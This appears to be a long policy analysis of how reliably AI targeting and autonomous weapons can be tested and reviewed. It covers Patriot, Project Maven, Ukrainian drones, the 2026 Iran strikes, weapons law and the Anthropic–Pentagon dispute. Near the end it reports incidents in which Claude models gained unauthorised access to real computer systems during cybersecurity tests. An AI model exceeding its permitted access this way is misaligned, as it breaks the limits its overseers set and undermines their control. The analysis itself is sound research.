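Evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents is also thin. For the NASA study *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. This kind of study can collect reported benefits, but it cannot measure accident rates with and without an assurance case. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS on a sepsis treatment recommender, a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system.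 These examples show that people can apply the method, but its developers are still evaluating how well it works.

Adelard addresses the remaining doubt by analysing the whole system before the AI component, and by using AI where the rest of the system can tolerate its unreliability. In most of its report, it also assumes that models stop learning before release, because showing that every possible later change is safe would probably be infeasible.

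Monitoring after release can expose errors in the safety case. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and was assessed with AMLAS. Use of the system showed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a failure that counting correct diagnoses would not have revealed. The original hazard analysis had not included this failure, and the team reconsidered the analysis after it was discovered. SCSC similarly warns that a vehicle may cause an accident or a near miss without being damaged itself, and it recommends regular analysis of vehicle logs.

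## Evidence from military tests and combat

Most weapons are rarely used. Patriot air-defence batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas Waymo's injury record covers more than 270 million miles. A live test may use up both an expensive missile and its target, so a test programme may consist of a few dozen shots. By the rule of three, a few dozen shots without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

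The results are also usually secret. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, notes that US defence projects develop their software in isolation, even from other classified projects, which limits outside checks. Most published figures come from officials' remarks and journalists' interviews, which seldom give the number of trials or define "accuracy".

Data on enemy equipment are scarce. Developers of driverless cars can photograph as many pedestrians as they like, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explained in 2021.

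It is also impossible to say how often a military weapon will encounter each condition. A robotaxi company can look up how often it rains in Phoenix, but an army may not know which country it will fight in next. The enemy also reacts to the weapon. If it learns that a detector misses vehicles under netting, it will put more of them under netting.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

Weapons that run the same program can all make the same mistake at once, as can robotaxis that share software. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so.

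Suppose a fleet of 1,000 weapons makes 1,000 attacks a day, each with a one in 1,000 chance of hitting something it should not. The fleet then makes one wrong attack a day on average. If the errors are independent, it makes ten or more on only about one day in nine million.

Now suppose that all the weapons run the same model. It makes no errors in familiar conditions but is wrong half the time in one unfamiliar condition, fresh snow, which covers the whole front on one day in 500. The average error rate is still one in 1,000, but the fleet makes no wrong attacks on 499 days and about 500 on the day with snow.

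If $K$ is the number of wrong attacks in a day, $N$ the number of attacks, $p$ the error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between any two errors on the same day, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = Np(1-p)\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

If errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), the standard deviation is about 1. In the snow example, $\rho$ is about 0.5 and the standard deviation is 22. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in tests, multiplies the variance by 11.

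Correlation also makes tests misleading. A 30-day trial of the whole fleet would include 30,000 attacks. If snow days occur at random, the trial would have a 94% chance of recording no errors. An analyst who saw no errors and treated the attacks as independent would put the error rate below one in 10,000, a limit ten times too low.

The harm depends on how quickly people can stop the fleet. If the attacks are spread evenly over ten hours and commanders need an hour to notice the problem and call a halt, the snow day produces about 50 wrong attacks instead of 500. But somebody has to see what the weapons hit and reach the weapons by radio, which jamming may prevent. An enemy who discovers the weakness will also try to create the condition more often than one day in 500.

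Running different models on different weapons helps only if the models fail on different inputs, but separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, as do models in an ensemble. People are also less independent than Scharre's contrast suggests, because crews who share training, rules and information can repeat one another's mistakes.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot combines a radar, computers and interceptor missiles. In 2003 it used programmed rules, not a learned model, to classify the objects its radar tracked. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

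The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together:

- The computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
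- The Tornado did not answer the coded radio challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

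Commanders then put the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery picked up what looked like a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the track was false and probably came from electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, and investigators could not establish why.

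Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice in about 41,000 coalition flights, or once in 20,500, a success rate of 99.995%. Those two mistakes were also 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate per flight produced a large share of wrong engagements. If Patriot had fired on one friendly flight in 4,500, it would have engaged as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

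The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the identification system had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Scharre adds that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. More testing would not have been enough, because people already knew about some of these faults.

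Once investigators had found the cause of the Tornado shootdown, engineers could read the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile and tighten them. A learned classifier has no written criteria to correct, so its developers would have to retrain it and then find out what else had changed.

### Recognition trials and Project Maven

Learned models have failed in a simpler way, by not recognising things in new surroundings. In the 2021 Air Force experiment, a program had been working with slanting views from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of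 missiles together, so the result does not show which change caused the errors.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has the longest public record. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its first deployment, in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Operators found this distracting and stopped using the software. After a contractor helped them adjust it, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen.

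Maven then had the same problem in each new region. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that models trained on desert footage failed in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. In March 2026, Air Force Times reported figures that Bloomberg had published in 2024, which also include a comparison with people.

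| System and conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Air Force experiment, new sensor and angle | about 25% |
| Maven, Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Maven, Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% |
| Maven, overall, published 2024 | about 60% |
| Human analysts, published 2024 | 84% |
| Maven, bad weather or poor visibility, published 2024 | below 30% |

These figures agree with the controlled experiments on distribution shift but are much less precise. The accounts do not separate missed tanks from lorries labelled as tanks, and only the second kind of error would lead a weapon to attack the wrong thing. Analysts probably do worse in snow as well, so comparing their 84% with Maven's score in bad weather would be unfair. The 2024 figures also do not measure the version that the United States used in Iran two years later.

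The models' scores in Ukraine began to recover after the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and the companies that supplied the models retrained them. By May 2022, American staff were frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in a day. But retraining took time, and Manson points out that speed matters most in the first days of a war.

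Later trials of AI planning tools produced errors that were harder to see. In a 2025 Air Force exercise, software suggested plans faster than people could, but some were not viable. One type of mistake was choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025), which takes an expert to notice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* likewise concluded that people still had to check the output.

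### Drones in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian attack drones now have terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video link and marks a target. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the link. Because the pilot chooses the target, these drones are not autonomous weapon systems as defined earlier.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of attack drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Most of that gain comes from overcoming jamming and pilot error on targets that people had already found, so it is weak evidence of how well a drone would find targets for itself.

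Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it is consistent with the drop in performance that Stein and colleagues measured on camouflaged vehicles. Matviyuk thinks the technology works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the newspaper said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person, and Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians.

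American efforts have met similar trouble. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), by a former Army aviation officer who interviewed American and Ukrainian specialists, finds that drone autonomy is improving but still needs a lot of help from pilots. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the United States was developing for a possible war with China. After a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, Maven's models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But a splash of seawater on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a vessel. A boat with several cameras would be less vulnerable, so the remedy may be to change the boat instead of the model.

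In one American test, a drone boat under tow accidentally switched to autonomous mode, turned and capsized the boat towing it. The captain ended up in the water with the drone boat coming towards him. The team stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. The same fault in an armed boat on operations could have had much worse consequences.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved AI-supported targeting on a new scale. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Object-recognition models pick out possible targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude helps rank them and speeds up the paperwork. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in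 the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

In these accounts people decided what to strike, so the campaign is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, although it shows how much a person's decision can come to depend on software. From reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in the Maven team's own decision process where a person had been involved. Software was taking over at three of them, with a person supervising at one. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

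CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven system did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people each worked eight hours to check 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. In September, witnesses similarly told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

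On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had stood inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

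Much less is known about why the school became a target. Sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not mention the school. Former military officials told Semafor that they blamed people rather than AI, because people had maintained the outdated data in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. It was unclear whether anyone had done an optional check of the underlying intelligence. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. They had received no official explanation when Air Force Times wrote about their letter later that month.

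The strike and the school's history are well documented. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, and AI's role is still only alleged. The error resembles concept shift, as when a vehicle is captured and used by the other side. Recognising the building perfectly or hitting the coordinates exactly would not have prevented the strike.

Speed could still have contributed to the mistake at Minab, even if no model made an error. If one target record in 1,000 is wrong and nobody catches it, about 13 of 13,000 strikes will hit the wrong place. A force working at a tenth of the speed would make one or two such strikes in the same 38 days and have more time to check each record. No public evidence establishes that lack of time caused the mistake.

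### Testing capacity in the United States

As the Pentagon has sped up its use of AI, it has reduced independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major weapons and report on them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own trials, but fewer outsiders now check them. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes testing and the assessment of civilian harm as sharply curtailed. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one.

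In January 2026 a new Pentagon strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not in statute, and required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. If testers ran 100 realistic trials a day for all 30 days without a failure, they could show only that the failure rate was below one in 1,000 under the conditions they had tried.

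Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old rules, but they argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it buys. In May the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of its four aims but did not assign it to any office or direct any money to it.

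Steckler identifies eight barriers to military AI and thinks most should be removed, including slow bureaucracy, entrenched habits and a weak industrial base. But he thinks the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He recommends investing in test environments and in "red teams", which act as an opponent trying to make the system fail.

Some useful checks take fairly little effort. Nagy proposes that Navy safety reviewers examine the amount and quality of a model's training data, including how well the data represent missing or faulty inputs, before they approve a weapon. Such a check could have shown the Maven team that its training data included too little snow, but it would not have revealed a condition that nobody thought to look for.

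On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The milestones Vincent describes cover guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

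### Fielding early and learning from use

Serious arguments favor putting such systems into service quickly. No test range can reproduce an enemy's camouflage, jamming and tactics, and the best data on them come from the war itself. Maven's models improved in Ukraine because people used them there, found that they failed and retrained them. Delay is also risky because, as Steckler warns, it may be too late to build the factories, train the units and write the doctrine that autonomous drones require once a major war starts.

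Some supporters argue that better recognition would already have saved lives. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed. Neither claim can be tested now, and the second is hard to reconcile with the record in Ukraine, where models failed when the season and equipment changed. A weaker version of the argument is reasonable, because people do make fatal mistakes, and software that detects a civilian whom a tired analyst has missed can prevent a death.

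The argument against rapid fielding is that rare failures are then discovered in combat. Manson gives an example from Afghanistan in 2001 that involved no AI. American troops were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset the target coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. An engineer could have found that fault in a bench test by changing the battery. Tests that can find such faults are worth running even though testing cannot anticipate everything an enemy will do.

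The harm a failure does also depends on what the system is allowed to do. When Maven failed to recognise tanks in the snow, it could not fire, and people could look at the same images and correct it. Developers can get much of the benefit of early use by running a model in shadow mode and recording where its output differs from human decisions. An army can then give the model more authority in the conditions where it has performed well, starting with a few weapons so that a shared fault does limited damage.

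This takes longer than giving the model authority immediately, and it works only if the enemy does not change too much in the meantime. It also requires finding out afterwards what was really there. Maven could not tell a destroyed tank from a working one, so it could not reliably check its own results. A drone that loses its video link before impact gives its developers even less to learn from, unless another drone or a soldier is watching.

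## What predictability the rules on weapons require

The law of armed conflict requires people to judge a weapon's effects before they use it, even though an army can learn a lot about a weapon in combat. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts its core principles as binding.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and they may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Under the rule on precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Article 36 also requires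 states to review each new weapon and decide whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

None of these rules sets a maximum failure probability. A stray missile does not by itself break the law, which requires a reasonable forecast based on the information available. For most weapons, the person making that forecast has already chosen the target, but for an autonomous weapon the forecast must cover what the weapon will select. Making it therefore requires knowing how the model tells one object from another.

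### Low, known and foreseeable failure

People who call for "predictable" weapons may mean that failures are few, that their rate is known, or that users can tell when they will happen. These meanings differ greatly. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches a road that 40 civilian lorries use each day. On nine days in ten it makes no errors. Every tenth day is market day, when half the lorries carry covered loads, and the weapon mistakes all of them for military vehicles. Over ten days it wrongly attacks 20 of 400 lorries, an error rate of 5%.

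A commander who knows only that rate expects two wrong attacks a day, and will either accept that number and approve an attack on market day that hits 20 civilian lorries, or reject it and give up nine days on which the weapon would have hit none. Knowing the rate exactly doesn't help the commander tell these days apart, and a lower rate would only make the bad days rarer or less bad.

Proportionality concerns a particular attack, so the forecast has to use what the commander knows about that day. If $k$ stands for this knowledge, $n_c$ for the number of civilian objects the weapon will examine in condition $c$, and $p_c$ for the chance that it attacks any one of them, then

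$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong attacks}\mid k] = \sum_c \Pr(c \mid k)\, n_c\, p_c.$$

Being able to foresee failures is therefore closest to what the law requires, but it is not enough. A weapon that is certain to hit covered lorries is perfectly predictable on market day, but using it then would be illegal. The commander needs to know $p_c$ for the conditions at hand, and that value must be low enough.

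The rules are harder to apply to conditions that nobody has listed. The Red Cross's commentary on Article 36 says that a state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, and a commander is not automatically at fault for an accident that no reasonable person would have expected. But reviewers now know that learned models can make errors with high confidence outside their training data, so they can foresee that some such failures will happen, but not which ones. The protocol does not settle whether this general knowledge should count against a weapon.

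### What a reviewer would need to know

A reviewer can assess a conventional bomb mainly from physical quantities, such as the size of the blast and how far from the aim point the bomb usually lands, which change little from one country to another. But a model's error rate can change with the season, so the reviewer needs different information.

| Rule | What people must foresee | What they need to know about the model |
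|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What the weapon will attack | How often it takes civilian objects for targets, in each condition of use |
| Proportionality | The civilian harm from this attack | The same rates, and how many wrong attacks one shared error could cause |
| Precautions | Whether people can check and cancel in time | How it responds to unfamiliar objects, and how long an operator has to intervene |
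| Weapons review | Which uses would be illegal | Where the evidence runs out |

An overall accuracy figure provides almost none of this. The last row of the table is the most useful in practice, because a review can approve a weapon for some circumstances and prohibit it in others. If a model has been tested only on warships in open water, a review could approve it for use there while still prohibiting it in harbours.

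Outsiders can rarely check such a review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its process. At UN talks in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

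### When the model changes

A review covers only the version that the reviewers examined. Suppose the old version of a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images and a retrained version makes 90. If the two have only 20 errors in common, the new version is wrong on 70 images that the old one classified correctly. If most of those 70 show ambulances, a reviewer should reject the update despite its better score.

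*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the expert group that runs the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), says that states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Since retraining can change any of a network's answers, the clause works only if every retraining is followed by at least a test. American policy comes close to requiring this. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

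Repeated review conflicts with the need for speed. If an enemy changes its camouflage every month and a review takes two months, the approved version will always be out of date. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future updates to an AI medical device, including the tests that each update must pass, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. As a possible compromise, weapons reviewers could do the same, with fixed tests and a pass mark for each condition. They would still need new tests for new camouflage.

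Learning during a mission is a harder problem, because a weapon may change between testing and attack, and two weapons that started out identical may come to behave differently. The draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". This leaves a gap, because a weapon's assigned target could remain "tanks" throughout the mission while its model gradually comes to classify tractors as tanks. Freezing the model's parameters before launch and retraining only at a base would close the gap, but the model would adapt more slowly.

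### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance to those where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

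One argument for an explicit ban on unpredictable weapons is that states would have to show that they can foresee their weapons' effects. If nobody can say what a weapon will attack, nobody can make the judgements that the law requires, and a commander who uses it anyway leaves other people's lives to chance. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, but each state decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its own weapons are indiscriminate.

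What this proposal would prohibit depends largely on how "sufficiently" is read. A strict reading would exclude every large neural network, since nobody can fully explain how one reaches its answers. A more moderate reading is possible because the proposed limits on use can make a weapon's effects foreseeable even when the model's behaviour isn't.

Suppose that a valley is empty of civilians when a weapon arrives, and that civilian vehicles enter at random, two an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters within $t$ hours is

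$$1-e^{-2t}.$$

That is 28% for a ten-minute search, 86% for an hour and practically 100% for six hours. If the weapon can also attack only once, it can hit at most one wrong target, however bad its model is. A timer and a counter are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, much like the reserve controllers used in aircraft.

Limits on duration and scale can reduce how much one needs to know about the model. A limit on the type of target usually can't, because the model itself decides whether an object is of that type. (Weapons that home in on a stored radar signal are a partial exception.) A limit on area also requires navigation that works under jamming and prior knowledge that the area is empty.

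The main objection to tight limits on search time and area is that they would rule out some military uses. An army that wants to find mobile missile launchers deep in enemy territory needs to search a wide area for a long time, often without a radio link. An enemy who learned the time limit could also hide until the search ended. Defenders of the limits can answer that this is also the use in which a commander is least able to foresee what the weapon will meet.

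### Directive 3000.09 and reliance on existing law

The United States argues that existing law governs every weapon, whatever technology it uses, and that states should apply that law through testing and review. Evidence about a particular weapon is a better basis for a decision than a general label. A treaty that banned a category of technology could also ban weapons that intercept missiles or hit targets more precisely than people can, and its definitions would soon be out of date.

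The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires testing to ensure that autonomous weapons function as anticipated in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask an operator for input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

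The phrase "as anticipated" requires predictability, which is a stricter standard than average accuracy. By mentioning adversaries, the directive also goes further than the civil standards for cars and aircraft, where hazards such as weather don't adapt to the vehicle. In a test, however, the testers have to imagine what an adversary would do. A team that spends two weeks looking for ways to fool a detector can show that certain tricks fail. A real enemy may have years, and can see which of its vehicles survive, so a passed test becomes weaker evidence as the enemy learns. The directive also doesn't specify how low the failure rate must be.

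The department is revising the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the department had not released the update by late September. It seems not to have done so by early December either, so the 2023 wording is still the latest public version.

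A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding and shortened testing. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), one aim of the memorandum is to ensure that systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable". Those properties are useful, but an operator can steer and stop a weapon without being able to foresee what it will attack if left alone.

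*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a Senate committee's proposal to put the review process into law. The committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the test against adaptive adversaries and makes the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for it. The draft would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help reviewers far more than the scattered press reports now available. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

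### Staged fielding and risk thresholds

Staged fielding is an option between a ban and a single approval. A weapon's model might first run in shadow mode, then propose targets for a person to confirm, then attack by itself in a small area, and later in a larger one.

A risk threshold would make the decision to move up a stage less arbitrary. Suppose the threshold for attacking alone is one wrong attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles examined. By the rule of three, the model must judge about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. A drone that only watches a busy road could record 100 judgements a day and reach 3,000 in a month. Someone would then have to establish what each vehicle was, and if errors cluster by day, the month could provide as few as 30 independent trials.

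A single threshold is also poorly suited to proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage in each case. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a weapon that examines 10,000 civilian vehicles on a motorway would attack about ten of them. The same rate could be acceptable at sea, where the weapon might encounter one fishing boat a week. A threshold works better as a minimum standard for fielding a weapon, and commanders still have to judge each attack after that.

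Introducing autonomous weapons in stages raises a moral problem that it doesn't raise for robotaxis, because civilians near a battlefield, unlike passengers in an early robotaxi, can't choose whether to take part in the trial. A losing army will also be tempted to skip stages, and it will have the least time to learn what those stages would have shown.

### The comparison with human error

Defenders of autonomy say critics compare machines with perfection rather than with soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or badly informed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot, which need not protect itself, could hold its fire in doubtful cases where a soldier would shoot first. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people, refusing to use it means more civilians die. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have "big advantages"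 under humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Correlated errors do not refute this argument. If a fleet of machines and a group of soldiers both make one wrong attack in 1,000 under the same conditions, they will make the same number on average, whether or not the machines' errors come together. Someone who cares only about the expected number of victims should be indifferent between the machines and the soldiers.

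Correlation does weaken the evidence that the two rates are equal. If any two errors on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ attacks on that day provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 attacks count as 91. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as two. A machine therefore needs a record over many different days and places before anyone can say that it beats people, and a large number of attacks in one campaign is a poor substitute.

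Machines and soldiers must also be compared under the same conditions. If an army uses machines in open desert and sends soldiers into towns, the machines will have the better record even if they are worse at telling civilians from fighters. The alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a person who uses the same recognition software and can overrule it. That person will catch some of its errors, though fewer if the software is usually right.

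A weapon that performs better than people might still not satisfy the law. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, so if a ten-minute time limit would prevent half of a machine's wrong attacks without much military disadvantage, they should impose it even if the machine already outperforms a tired soldier. The comparison with people is strongest for narrow tasks with plenty of varied evidence, such as intercepting missiles over open water. For finding vehicles among civilian traffic, nobody has published the error rates needed to make the comparison.

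### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should decide whether a model is reliable enough. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for the Pentagon's classified networks under contracts that had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

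Amodei did not object to such weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons vital in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

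The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. There is a serious argument for that refusal. Elected governments are accountable for the use of force in a way that suppliers setting their own private rules are not. An army that depends on software also has to know that its supplier will not withdraw it during a war because of a disagreement about a mission. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

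On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon agreed terms that tie its limits on autonomous weapons to what the law and department policy require. The war with Iran began on 28 February, with Claude still in use for targeting. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

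According to Small Wars Journal (2026), June's presidential memorandum requires, among other things, contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, connects the order to update Directive 3000.09 with the February dispute. Tan also points out that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is a problem for any contract that excludes them.

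On paper, Anthropic's and the Pentagon's positions are closer than their dispute suggests. If nobody can foresee a weapon's effects well enough to judge them, using it is unlawful, so "any lawful use" would exclude it too. They disagree about who decides whether the effects are foreseeable enough, and on what evidence. Anthropic trained the models and knows them better than the Pentagon, which has been cutting its independent testers. But the Pentagon knows the sensors, targets and rules of engagement, which Anthropic doesn't, so a sound review would need information from both.

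Amodei gave no failure rates, so his statement is an informed opinion from someone with access to unpublished tests. Some support came later, on 30 July, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents are weak evidence about how well a model recognises tanks, but they show that the developer of a frontier model failed to foresee what it would do in an unusual situation. Amodei's statement also concerns general-purpose models, so it does not apply directly to a small detector that a weapon maker has trained for one task, which may be easier to test.

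### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Decisions require consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be legally binding.

The December 2025 draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It says states should ensure the effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", including through limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. These are largely the limits the Red Cross proposed. The draft also calls for "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use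 in operational environments".

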